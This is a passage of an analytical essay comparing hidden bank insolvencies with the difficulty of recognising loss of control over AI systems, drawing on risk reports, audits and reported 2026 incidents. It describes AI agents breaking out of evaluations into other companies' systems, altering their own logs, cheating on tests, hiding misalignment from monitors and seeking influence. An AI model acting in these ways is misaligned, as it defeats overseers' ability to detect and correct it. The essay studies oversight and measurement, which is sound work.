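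An AI model under examination may itself be concealing the failure, which leaves examiners fewer ways around the concealment. But developers have some advantages over bank examiners. They can inspect a model's internal computations, though imperfectly, and can run the model on the same case a thousand times with small changes. A model's ability to respond to examination therefore makes the examiner's job harder but not hopeless, at least while the examiner is more capable than the model.

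### Good figures and no way back

Oversight might also fail without any system setting out to fool its examiners, as the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described in *What failure looks like* (2019). Some goals are easier to measure over short periods than others. A police force can count reported crimes more easily than it can tell how much crime it has prevented, and an investor can see wealth on paper more easily than real control over resources. Machine learning widens this gap because it finds what works by testing huge numbers of strategies against a measurable target.

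For a while, people notice when pursuing a target no longer serves the real aim, and they choose a better target or forbid the worst abuses. As the world grows more complicated, these corrections become too difficult for people, so they hand the work to AI systems, which pursue measurable targets of their own. Reported crime might then fall, for example, because somebody is suppressing complaints. Millions of systems pursuing simpler goals would together obstruct attempts at larger corrections.

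The thrifts had a mild version of this problem. Regulatory capital was the measurable target, and goodwill raised it without making any thrift sounder. But critics had a second measure, which left out intangible assets and exposed the insolvencies that the official rules hid. In Christiano's story, the second measure would come from systems under the same pressure to make things look good, and there may be no "discrete point where consensus recognizes that things have gone off the rails". He also expects people to really get richer for some time, so even accurate figures could reassure them, whereas a thrift that earned 6% and paid 10% lost money every year.

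The second half of Christiano's essay is about AI systems that seek influence for its own sake. Training keeps whatever performs well, and performing well is a good way to gain influence, so training might not remove such systems. They would be useful and look harmless while people could still replace them. Eventually society would depend on automation so heavily that it could not recover if many systems failed together. The systems would then have more to gain from the aftermath of a catastrophe than from continued good behaviour. Depositors ran on banks when they lost confidence, and governments could still pay at that point, but in this story the failure becomes visible because recovery is no longer possible.

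Recovery might also become impossible even if no catastrophe occurs. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano imagined people delegating their work to about 100 billion AI employees. The people would have no other way to do the work, and the AI workforce could stop them if they tried to take it back. Eventually they would be unable to undo the change.

If this is right, waiting is more dangerous than it was at the thrifts, where it only raised costs. Suppose that a hidden control failure has a 10% chance each year of becoming irreversible. The chance that it is still reversible after six years is 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53, so an overseer who took as long as the thrift supervisors did would be too late nearly half the time. The 10% is only an assumption, but any constant risk makes an irreversible outcome more likely with each year of waiting. Hoping for better conditions, as thrift supervisors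 did, is also much harder to defend when waiting can rule out every remedy.

Someone could grant all of this and still treat the banks as a lower bound on the delay, since the lack of dollar accounts and outside prices gives little reason to expect AI overseers to be quicker. But Karnofsky and Christiano do undermine the expectation that AI failures will end as the bank failures did, with the authorities finally acting, paying the bill and moving on. Most AI failures may still end that way. Christiano's irreversible cases require people to have already delegated a great deal to AI, and he says that any precise vision of catastrophe is very unlikely to come true.

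### Whether control fails on a date

Narayanan and Kapoor think that people can govern AI much as they have governed other powerful general-purpose technologies. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they restate their central claim that a long causal chain separates an increase in what AI can do from its effects on society, and that both benefits and risks arise when people deploy a system, not when a company develops it. People can therefore intervene at many points along that chain.

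This makes insolvency look like the wrong model. On a given date a bank's assets are worth more than its debts or they are worth less, and in principle somebody could name the day on which it crossed the line. Control has no obvious line. Narayanan and Kapoor describe two extremes, one in which people leave every safety decision to the model and another in which a person approves each action. Most of the useful methods lie somewhere between:

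- periodic audits, and monitors that alert a person when a system behaves unexpectedly
- circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a set threshold
- access to only those files and tools that a task needs
- designs that let people reverse an action
- simpler, more dependable AI systems that supervise more capable ones

Some of these may work in a particular system while others do not. It may then be impossible to say when control failed, and so to measure how long anybody took to admit it.

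Safety engineers have reached a similar position in a different way. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) treats people, organisations and machines as one control structure and looks for the causes of an accident throughout it. *Engineering a Safer World*, a forum essay on the same tradition, describes loss of control as an unfolding process, or even a vicious cycle, more than a single decisive moment.

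That seems right as a description, but a matter of degree can stay hidden just as a fact can. Suppose a system has four safeguards that fail independently, and each misses one harmful action in ten. One harmful action in 10,000 gets past all four. If two of the safeguards stop working and nobody notices, one in 100 gets through. Control is then a hundred times weaker, though it would be hard to say that it has failed. If the system rarely attempts anything harmful, there may be no visible sign of the change for a long time. The safeguards may also not fail independently. If all four miss the same actions, perhaps because the model behaves differently whenever it is monitored, one harmful action in ten gets through from the start.

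Insolvency is also partly a matter of judgment. The market value of an untraded loan is an estimate, and the count of insolvent thrifts varied almost tenfold depending on how goodwill was treated. Supervisors made insolvency a yes-or-no question by choosing a capital requirement, and AI overseers could choose thresholds too. Some questions about control already have definite answers for a given date, such as whether a shutdown order worked or whether an agent reached a network that was closed to it.

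Christiano would agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that there may be no specific date on which control fails. They infer that people will have many chances to correct a system's course, but he fears that there will be no point at which anyone has to act.

### Small failures in public

The more substantial argument against a gloomy forecast is that organisations don't give important decisions to untested machines. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would switch it off and redesign it, and they would never let it make important decisions. A system gets more responsibility only after it has proved reliable with less, so its faults should appear while they can do little harm.

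Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence is from self-driving cars. Waymo, which reportedly had a strong safety culture, did best commercially. Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. Cruise expanded aggressively and lost its licence, which contributed to its closure. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that safety caused much of the difference in success, and they expect poorly controlled AI to make too many mistakes to be good business. Regulators helped by maintaining the threat of revoking a licence.

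They also offer social media feeds, another kind of AI, as a counterexample. When a car hits somebody, people can easily trace the harm to the car. The harms attributed to feeds are much harder to trace, and after years of research the evidence remains contested and regulators have been slow. Uses of AI will differ in how easily their harms can be traced. Thrift losses were traceable in principle and still went unacknowledged, so traceable harm may be necessary for quick recognition but not sufficient.

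Incidents in 2026 were a harder test of the argument. Hundreds of OpenAI agents gained access to the internet during an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. Other OpenAI agents communicated through an old wiki despite restrictions, or attacked a software repository. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* (2026), models at Anthropic also escaped internal testing.

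In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue that these incidents support their position overall. The agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their traces, and the public reacted fiercely. A thrift's depositors never got to see the problem so early, with so little harm done.

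But the incidents also count against part of the original argument, as Kapoor and Narayanan partly acknowledge. They had expected risks to arise at deployment, but these attacks on other people's computers happened during development and evaluation, the supposedly low-stakes stage at which a system proves itself. They write that they were "too confident" that companies would take basic precautions, and that they underestimated how fast AI would improve at tasks such as hacking. Their 2025 guide said that controlling AI without first solving alignment didn't seem particularly hard. A year later, they say that control is not a solved problem and will keep pace with AI only if companies and governments invest in it.

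They add that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion. They mean this as a hopeful point, since it suggests a remedy is available. It also makes the AI case more similar to that of the thrifts, where ignorance wasn't the main obstacle either.

Selection is a problem here too, because the agents that came to light may have been bad at hiding their traces, in which case they reveal little about agents that are good at it. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a reply from the group behind *AI 2027*, accepts that monitoring and access limits are valuable while AI systems are near human level, but expects them to fail against much more capable ones. It contrasts ordinary computer security with espionage. An intelligence agency has to worry about its staff's loyalty as well as its passwords, whereas an email provider can assume that its own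 spam filter isn't plotting against it.

The AI Futures Project also disputes that systems have to prove themselves before people rely on them, arguing that the most aggressive adopters set the pace. In 2025 the chatbot Grok, after an update that the group describes as untested, declared itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. Its operator took it down briefly and then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions despite this highly visible failure. The group also cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, which suggests that professionals were adopting AI without waiting for their institutions to vet it. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such surveys mix dangerous uses with mundane ones. In the American Medical Association's figures, about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11%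 the year before. Adoption in the riskiest uses may thus have been slower than such surveys suggest, but the Grok example doesn't depend on survey data.

People can also learn little from a public failure. Soon after the Hugging Face intrusion, a columnist at the technology newsletter Platformer complained in *A big week for AI denialism* (2026) that few people seemed ready to acknowledge the intrusion's implications. The columnist discloses having a fiancé who works at Anthropic, an OpenAI rival. Kapoor and Narayanan saw a strong reaction by September, so the first week may have been a poor guide to how people would respond. They leave open whether that reaction will change what companies do.

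The two camps also differ on how much proof should come before action. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that further research could settle the matter. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which had about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until astronomers measured its path more precisely. The AI Futures Project answers with the coronavirus in early March 2020, when some people dismissed a pandemic as unproven because it required assumptions about how the virus would spread outside China. Waiting for better measurements is sensible when an asteroid is years away, but harmful when a threat doubles every few days. In the meantime, Narayanan and Kapoor want early-warning systems, compulsory reporting of harmful incidents and legal protection for whistleblowers, all of which would shorten the recognition lag if the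 gloomier camp turned out to be right.

### What developers choose to publish

The managers of an insolvent thrift in 1983 had no reason to reveal the market value of its mortgages, which would have exposed the insolvency, whereas AI developers regularly publish accounts of their systems' failures. Fortune's *OpenAI: Our models accidentally compromised Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI itself disclosed in a blog post that its models had broken out of a controlled environment and into another company's systems.

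The contrast is real, but OpenAI probably had little choice about disclosing the breach, since the victim was a separate company that could have investigated and gone public itself. Disclosure can also benefit the developer. Lawfare argues that OpenAI turned the crisis to its advantage, because a warning about how dangerous a model is also advertises how powerful it is. The historian Lee Vinsel calls this kind of warning "criti-hype". Lawfare says explicitly that it isn't accusing OpenAI of staging the breach. If the argument is right, developers have more reason to publish a failure that makes a model look formidable than one that makes their monitoring look careless, even though an overseer would most need to hear about the second kind.

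Narayanan and Kapoor don't rely on developers to be candid either. They note that existing incident databases draw on news reports, which cover some kinds of failure much better than others. In *Common Ground*, they and their opponents call for mandatory transparency about safety measures, regular independent audits and stronger protection for whistleblowers, and agree that rapid gains in AI capability would be dangerous if they happened in secret. Narayanan and Kapoor's support for these measures is perhaps the best reply to the claim that AI's failures are already public enough, because they are among the people with most reason to make that claim.

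### Where the three views part

The disagreement depends on four questions of fact. These are connected because investors can hardly price a danger that nobody can measure, and there is less to gain from delaying recognition of a failure if outside events will soon expose it anyway. Someone could still agree with the pessimists about measurement and with Narayanan and Kapoor about how often failures are exposed.

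| Question | AI will repeat the banks' delay | The comparison is too hopeful | The comparison is too gloomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a usable measure of control? | Perhaps a rough one, but overseers could have it and still wait | No, because a capable model can distort the tests | Partly, through audits, monitoring and incident reports |
| Do prices carry the news? | They might, and officials could ignore them | No, because profits may rise while control slips away | Yes, where customers and investors can trace the harm to the product |
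| Does anything force recognition? | An outside event, probably a late one | Perhaps nothing before the point of no return | Frequent small failures, well before a large one |
| Who gains from waiting? | Developers, and officials who want to avoid blame | The same people, and possibly the AI system | Fewer people than at the banks, because unreliable AI is bad business |

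## Whether AI has anything like a bank's ledger

The thrifts' official accounts were badly wrong, but outsiders were able to estimate the error because everyone agreed that the accounts were supposed to show how many dollars a thrift would have left if it sold everything and paid its debts. Nobody has defined a comparable quantity for control over an AI system. However, developers and evaluators do publish counts, percentages and ratings, which an outsider might be able to use to correct a developer's overly favourable account.

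### How outsiders corrected the banks

The simplest correction was to leave out goodwill and other intangible assets, which can't be used to repay depositors. A thrift that reports $4m of capital but counts $6m of goodwill among its assets has −$2m of capital without the goodwill. This kind of subtraction produced the much higher count of insolvent thrifts for 1984.

Correcting for the fall in the value of mortgages took more work, but the main inputs were public, namely market interest rates and the rates and terms of the mortgages. Edward Kane put hidden losses at over $100bn, while the national commission put the cost of closing the insolvent thrifts at $25bn. Most of the gap can probably be explained by differences in what they counted and when. The commission included only thrifts that were already insolvent on tangible book value, it assumed a shortfall of 10%, and interest rates had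 fallen by the time of its estimate. Anyone who doubted either figure could change an assumption and redo the calculation.

Japan's bad loans were harder to estimate from outside. A loan to a property company was worth what the bank could recover from the company and its land. Outsiders could learn little about that from interest rates, so they had no simple way to correct the finance ministry's understated total. Caballero and colleagues devised a test that gives the share of companies that banks were propping up, but not how much the banks had lost. To learn that, someone had to examine the borrowers and value the land, as inspectors eventually did.

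An agreed quantity gives an inspector something definite to look for, though it doesn't guarantee a quick correction. Losses on mortgages and office blocks can also be added together in dollars, and zero net worth is an obvious threshold for insolvency.

### Counting incidents

An AI ledger would most naturally start with a list of occasions on which systems misbehaved. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compiled one of the best available for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and information about how staff used and monitored them. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

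It organised the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could survive a serious effort to remove it. METR expected this limit to weaken substantially within months.

METR's report drew on 44 documented incidents of misalignment, according to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a machine-made summary of the report. The summary also reports that 16% of the agents' successes on hard tasks involved cheating, and that monitors caught more than 80% of bad behaviour in artificial scenarios. Incidents are valuable evidence because no one has to argue about whether a model would exceed its authority if it already has.

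But the count of 44 incidents is hard to interpret. It has no denominator, so it gives no rate, and it would change for reasons unrelated to the models' behaviour. If companies used their agents three times as much and monitors caught twice the share of incidents, the same behaviour would produce a count of 44 × 3 × 2 = 264. A company with weak monitoring would report few incidents and look safe.

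The incidents also differ from one another. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) plots them by how far the agent overreached and how deceptive it was. This is more informative than a count, but an agent that openly deletes a database and one that lies about a trivial task sit in opposite corners. Deciding which is worse requires weighting the two axes, and nobody has agreed on the weights.

Anthropic's search for incidents illustrates how much a count depends on where people look. In July 2026 the company disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan missed a set of transcripts, and that in August the company found a fourth incident among them. It then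 widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, Claude reviewed those, and the search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is a rate of one in 47,000, and four in 481 million is one in 120 million. Neither rate measures how dangerous the models are, because the first search covered tests where trouble was likely and the second covered almost everything. The fourth incident dated from January, so about seven months passed before anyone noticed it. That is one of the few figures for the delay *before* detection, which was close to zero for the thrifts. It comes from a company that was searching hard by then, and it doesn't cover incidents that no search has found.

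The wider search does have something in common with the banks' corrections. Whether a model had reached a real system was a question of fact, so more searching could show that the figure of three was wrong.

METR's count has further gaps. Companies could withdraw silently at any point before they approved the use of their information. METR also admits that it omitted some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and did not consider central. URIBurner notes that the assessment excluded indirect undermining of human control, in which systems weaken oversight without starting a rogue deployment. This resembles the slow loss of control that Christiano describes, and it may never produce a discrete incident to count.

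### Cheating rates

A percentage from a standard test avoids some of these problems, since every model faces the same tasks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, includes such a test for reward hacking. An agent reward hacks when it finds a shortcut that satisfies the scoring system without doing the job properly. The tracker scores 20 models by the share of runs in which they cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%.

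*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) also reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 50.9%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash came last with 62.8%. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

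The test clearly separates the best models from the worst. It is less reliable for models ranked close together, because the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. It pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to developers.

An average over scenarios can also hide how a model's cheating is distributed, which an overseer needs to know. A model that cheats in every run of one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, and so would a model that cheats in 4% of the runs of every scenario. But the first model has a single defect that its developer could look for, and it would cheat every time an operator used it for that kind of work.

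A cheating rate is like the share of a bank's borrowers who default. That share would be useful to know, but it leaves out how much each borrower owed and how much capital the bank had to absorb the loss. An agent may be under control even if it cheats in 8% of runs, provided monitors catch it and people can reverse what it did. But it may not be under control even at 0.8% if it cheats only when the stakes are high and nobody is watching.

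Even the apparently simple matter of how often models cheat has produced wildly different answers. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs individually. He contrasts his results with two earlier audits:

| Audit | Cheating | As a share of |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, the US standards agency | 0.3% | All logs from one benchmark |
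| The Meerkat study | 3.4% | Successful runs |
| Kouremetis, ordinary instructions | 37.1% | Successful runs |
| Kouremetis, ordinary instructions | 15.4% | All runs |

The last row follows from his other figures. Models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so they passed 15.4% by cheating, which is 37% of all passes. He also reports a "cheat propensity" of 33.0%, which is probably higher than 15.4% because it includes attempts where the model cheated and still failed. The same runs therefore give a cheating rate of 15%, 33% or 37%, depending on which attempts the auditor counts and which total they are divided by.

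The choice of denominator doesn't explain all of the disagreement, because Meerkat and Kouremetis both used successful runs and their results still differ by a factor of eleven. They may have tested different models on different tasks, or one search may have been more thorough. Two analysts who disagreed this much about a thrift could find the reason by comparing the interest rates they used, but here they would have to reread the transcripts and agree on what counts as cheating.

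Instructions also changed the figures. When Kouremetis listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the propensity to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight models still passed tasks by cheating, the strictest wording made four models worse, and some of the cheating moved from searching the web to probing the test's infrastructure. A cheating rate therefore depends on the model, the task and the instructions, so somebody who uses the model with other instructions can't assume the same rate.

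### Anthropic's chain of claims

Risk reports are the nearest thing AI has to a balance sheet, since each brings the evidence together and ends with an overall judgment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, is among the most elaborate. Its 186 pages cover models the company had by 15 July. The two most important are Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2, which was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5.

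Anthropic considers eight routes from misalignment to catastrophe. For example, a model might deliberately do safety research badly, plant hidden code to help a later model, copy itself to outside computers, or influence government decisions. Anthropic also divides misalignment into three kinds. Some is already known. Some might be unknown and pervasive, affecting the model's behaviour across a wide range of situations. Some might be unknown and context-dependent, appearing only in response to particular inputs. For each kind, the risk is roughly the chance that the misalignment exists, multiplied by the harm it would do and the chance that nothing stops it.

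| Kind of misalignment | Does it exist? | Expected harm | Would something stop a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Yes, Anthropic has seen it | Low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely | No separate estimate | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Included in expected harm | Low | Likely |

The last two claims in the argument are that no important danger lies outside the eight routes and that there is little risk of someone deliberately building misalignment into a model.

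This has the form of an accounting identity, but the terms to be multiplied are words like "low" and "likely to be mitigated", so two careful readers could start from the same terms and reach different ratings. Anthropic would probably reply, reasonably, that invented probabilities would be worse.

Much of the chain also depends on the prior claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, by which Anthropic means the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight it uses to evaluate and restrain them. A clean record is good evidence if the models lack this ability, but hardly any evidence if they have it.

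Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model is severely misaligned. Monitoring never raises a false alarm, and it finds nothing. If it would have caught a misaligned model 90% of the time, the chance of misalignment falls to

0.05 × 0.1 / (0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95) ≈ 0.5%

If the model could hide well enough that monitoring would have caught it only 10% of the time, the same clean record lowers the chance only slightly, to about 4.5%, rather than cutting it tenfold as in the other case.

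Anthropic lists this weakness among its assessment's limitations, along with the possibility that capabilities change suddenly as models grow. It also included Claude's review of the assessment. That review might catch errors, but it comes from the same family of models whose trustworthiness is in dispute.

### Why the rating changed

In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in high-stakes settings as very low. In August it raised the rating to low, while noting that the evidence could still plausibly support the old one. The change seems to reflect greater doubt more than newly discovered damage. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged growing uncertainty about the risks from autonomous systems. The Hugging Face incident had also weakened one of Anthropic's supporting arguments,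 that misalignment this severe would not arise unless somebody trained for it.

Anthropic deserves credit for raising the risk rating when it became less certain. A thrift in 1983 that became less sure of its mortgages could leave its book value unchanged. But a rating that rises with uncertainty combines the estimated risk with the quality of the evidence, and an overseer would like to see these separately. "Low" might mean that the company has good evidence of a small risk, or that it has poor evidence and a best guess, which is a much stronger reason to investigate.

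In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

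METR describes the review as relatively lightweight. It relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review. Still, the doubt about methods is more serious than a disagreement over the rating would have been. An accountant who says that a thrift is probably solvent, but that its books would look the same if it weren't, has removed most of the support for that opinion.

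The agreement also won't last long. If models are safe mainly because they aren't capable enough to do great harm, the argument weakens with every more capable model. Overseers need to know when it fails, which is becoming harder to determine. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues concluded in another METR publication, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

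One reason is that tests become saturated, meaning that models pass nearly every task and the test can no longer distinguish a model that is just good enough from one that is far better. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that the company's best task-based evaluations for automated research had saturated, and that the company was less confident than before in its "low" rating for that risk.

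### A threshold with a number in it

Anthropic's assessment treats automated research and development as a separate danger. The concern is that models could speed up AI research so much that human oversight can't keep up. The company has a numerical threshold for this danger, which is twice the rate of progress before AI assistance. Of all these measures, this threshold is the closest to a bank's capital requirement.

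The evidence on whether models have crossed the threshold has been limited. Anthropic's task-based tests were saturated, so its February conclusion about automated research rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Even if the 16 had been a random sample and had all said that the model could not do their work, up to 17% of all staff might have disagreed (at the usual 95% confidence level). In its summary of the review, METR (2026) adds that Anthropic counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR called the evidence inadequate but accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low, based on other evidence that included its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

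METR's March review of Anthropic's separate sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 also relied partly on this second kind of evidence, noting that the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident (METR, 2026). That is reasonable evidence about dangers that would appear quickly. It is worryingly weak evidence of a sound underlying condition, because an insolvent thrift could also keep making its payments.

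By the autumn METR had far better access, but the answer was still unclear. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The available information was also hard to interpret. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators saw extensive private evidence, though Anthropic redacted most of what they found most informative. Much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure what it amounted to. A bank examiner with access to the vault can count what is there, whereas these evaluators still had to argue about what the evidence meant after they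 had seen it.

One difficulty is that "twice as fast" can mean different things. According to Benzinga, Anthropic said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. In November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported a finding that the company was developing AI twice as quickly as last year. Both could be true. Suppose the pace doubled over the year, and that extra staff and computing power would have raised it by half with no change in AI assistance. The extra help from AI then accounts for a factor of 2/1.5 ≈ 1.33. If AI was already making research 1.4 times faster last year, its total effect is now 1.4 × 1.33 ≈ 1.87, just below the twofold threshold, but if last year's figure was 1.6, the total is 2.13, which is above it.

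Nobody observes the 1.4 or the 1.6, because Anthropic's threshold compares the company with a copy of itself without AI, and no such copy exists. A regulator who doubted a thrift's capital, by contrast, could look up the price of a similar mortgage.

Anthropic also sets the threshold, and changed it between the February and August reports. It may have had good reasons, since older definitions can turn out to measure the wrong thing. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects developers to revise a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. If he is right, the threshold will be least dependable when it is supposed to force a decision. The thrifts' supervisor similarly lowered its capital requirement twice, but critics could still measure thrifts against the old 5% because the underlying capital figures remained available.

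### Models that recognise tests

All of these measures rely to some extent on models behaving in tests as they do elsewhere. Researchers call a model's ability to tell that it is being tested evaluation awareness. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to say which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets came from tests and which came from real use. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given one transcript of each kind, it would rate the one from a test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. The human comparison group scored 0.92.

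Those models are well over a year old, and their successors are much more capable. The experiment also measured only whether models can recognise a test, not whether they behave differently because of it. But Anthropic lists as a limitation of its alignment assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common than it thinks, although it believes the assessment withstands the problem. The extent of this awareness is hard to establish from what models write, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

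Even partial recognition could distort a cheating rate badly. Suppose a model cheats in 20% of ordinary runs but in only 1% of runs that it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of tests, evaluators will measure

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 20% = 4.8%

A later version that recognises 99% of tests will score about 1.2%. The published rate will have fallen by three-quarters, although the model is just as likely to cheat in real work. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) raises much the same worry as Karnofsky, that training may simply have taught models to game the alignment benchmarks that companies report.

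A model may also treat a real situation as a test and harm real victims. In Anthropic's four incidents, the evaluators told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. It is therefore hard to tell from the incidents how Claude would act if it knew the systems were real, and they can be read as either reassuring or alarming.

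The records that evaluators use to reconstruct such events aren't entirely safe either. In the 2026 OpenAI incident, agents altered some of their own records. Storing logs where agents can't reach them can give AI overseers some of the protection that outside interest rates gave the thrifts' critics. This is standard practice in computer security and doesn't require solving the problem of measuring control.

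### Entries that don't add up to a total

Some facts about AI do behave like entries in a ledger. Since May 2025, Anthropic has deployed models with filters meant to stop them from helping anyone make a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters weren't running on those chats for eleven months, until April 2026. When Anthropic discovered the gap, it disclosed it and revised its earlier rating for that risk. The original entry was false, but it concerned a definite fact and was eventually corrected to match it.

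Such facts are very useful measures, but they have no common unit in which to combine them. One developer might have reported ten incidents, have a model that cheats in 1% of runs, and rate its own risk as low. Another might have reported three incidents, have a model that cheats in 8% of runs, and rate its risk as very low. Nobody could say which was closer to losing control. An analyst comparing a thrift loaded with goodwill to one loaded with old mortgages could convert both problems into dollars and name the weaker thrift.

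Banks' capital rules are partly a convention too. Regulators decided how much capital each kind of loan required, and AI overseers could likewise assign weights to incidents, cheating rates and monitoring gaps, as Mehta proposes for a different set of measures. A rough index of this sort might well be better than nothing. But the banking rules could be checked against actual failures. When thrifts failed, the government found out what their assets were really worth, and it became clear that regulatory capital had been the wrong thing to count. An AI index can't yet be checked this way, because there have been no confirmed severe control failures.

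AI has no agreed threshold for control failure either. Banks had a natural one in zero net worth, even though supervisors ignored it. AI companies set their own thresholds, and official definitions of loss of control differ even on whether it must be hard to reverse.

Cotra, who works at METR, thinks much of the current talk about auditing and verification is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a system might try to undermine human control. She also considers companies' claims too imprecise to verify or disprove. She would rather see companies and outside investigators publish far more of the underlying evidence so that other scientists can judge it. On this view, AI does not yet have anything like a bank's ledger, because people are still working out what to measure.

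AI therefore has several partial measures, without a common unit or an agreed threshold. That is worse than what the thrifts' critics had. The thrifts' defenders had to argue that a known shortfall didn't matter, whereas an AI developer may be able to argue in good faith that there is no shortfall, by pointing to whichever measure looks best. For the July models, Anthropic and METR both called the risk low but disagreed about whether an early-warning threshold might already have been passed, and no further calculation would have settled the disagreement.

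## What market prices reveal about hidden losses

Market prices were a weaker check on banks with hidden losses than one might expect. Investors and lenders can lose money by misjudging a company's condition, so prices should reflect what they have found out, including things missing from the accounts. If AI has no such prices, the comparison with banks is too optimistic about detecting control failures, but less so than if bank prices had been a reliable check.

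### Why insolvent thrifts' shares were worth something

Shares in insolvent thrifts often traded above zero, even though owners are paid only after depositors and nothing would have been left for them. The shares had value because the owners would keep the gains if the thrift recovered, while the insurer would cover most of the loss if it didn't.

The thrift in the earlier worked example was $29m short on the day interest rates rose. Suppose rates have a one-in-three chance of falling back within a year and otherwise stay where they are.

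| After one year | Chance | Net worth at market value | Owners get | Insurer pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rates fall back to 6% | 1/3 | +$1.5m | $1.5m | nothing |
| Rates stay at 12% | 2/3 | −$30.5m | nothing | $30.5m |

Ignoring discounting, the shares are worth 1/3 × $1.5m = $0.5m, and the insurer can expect to lose 2/3 × $30.5m ≈ $20m. A buyer who knew the thrift was insolvent would still pay $0.5m for the shares.

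The shares have this value only if the supervisor leaves the thrift open for the year, so their price partly reflects whether investors expect forbearance. Economists tested this in the 1980s by comparing the stock market's valuation of thrifts with the net worth in their accounts. Market value rose with book value and with the value of assets missing from the accounts, including the insurer's guarantee, a major one. Among thrifts that the market valued above book, market value was also related to measures of the insurer's forbearance. Brickley and James (1986) found that thrift shares earned higher returns when the insurer extended forbearance.

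Share prices could therefore rise *because* officials were ignoring losses. A supervisor who was reassured by a high share price might have been seeing the effect of their own leniency. Many thrifts had no share price, because they belonged to their savers.

### The Japan premium

Lenders without a guarantee have more reason to be careful. From the summer of 1995, Japanese banks borrowing dollars from foreign banks had to pay more than their American and British competitors. Bankers called the difference the Japan premium. According to FlightGlobal, an aviation publication, it reached 50–60 basis points (0.5–0.6 percentage points) that October, which added $5m–6m a year to the cost of borrowing $1bn.

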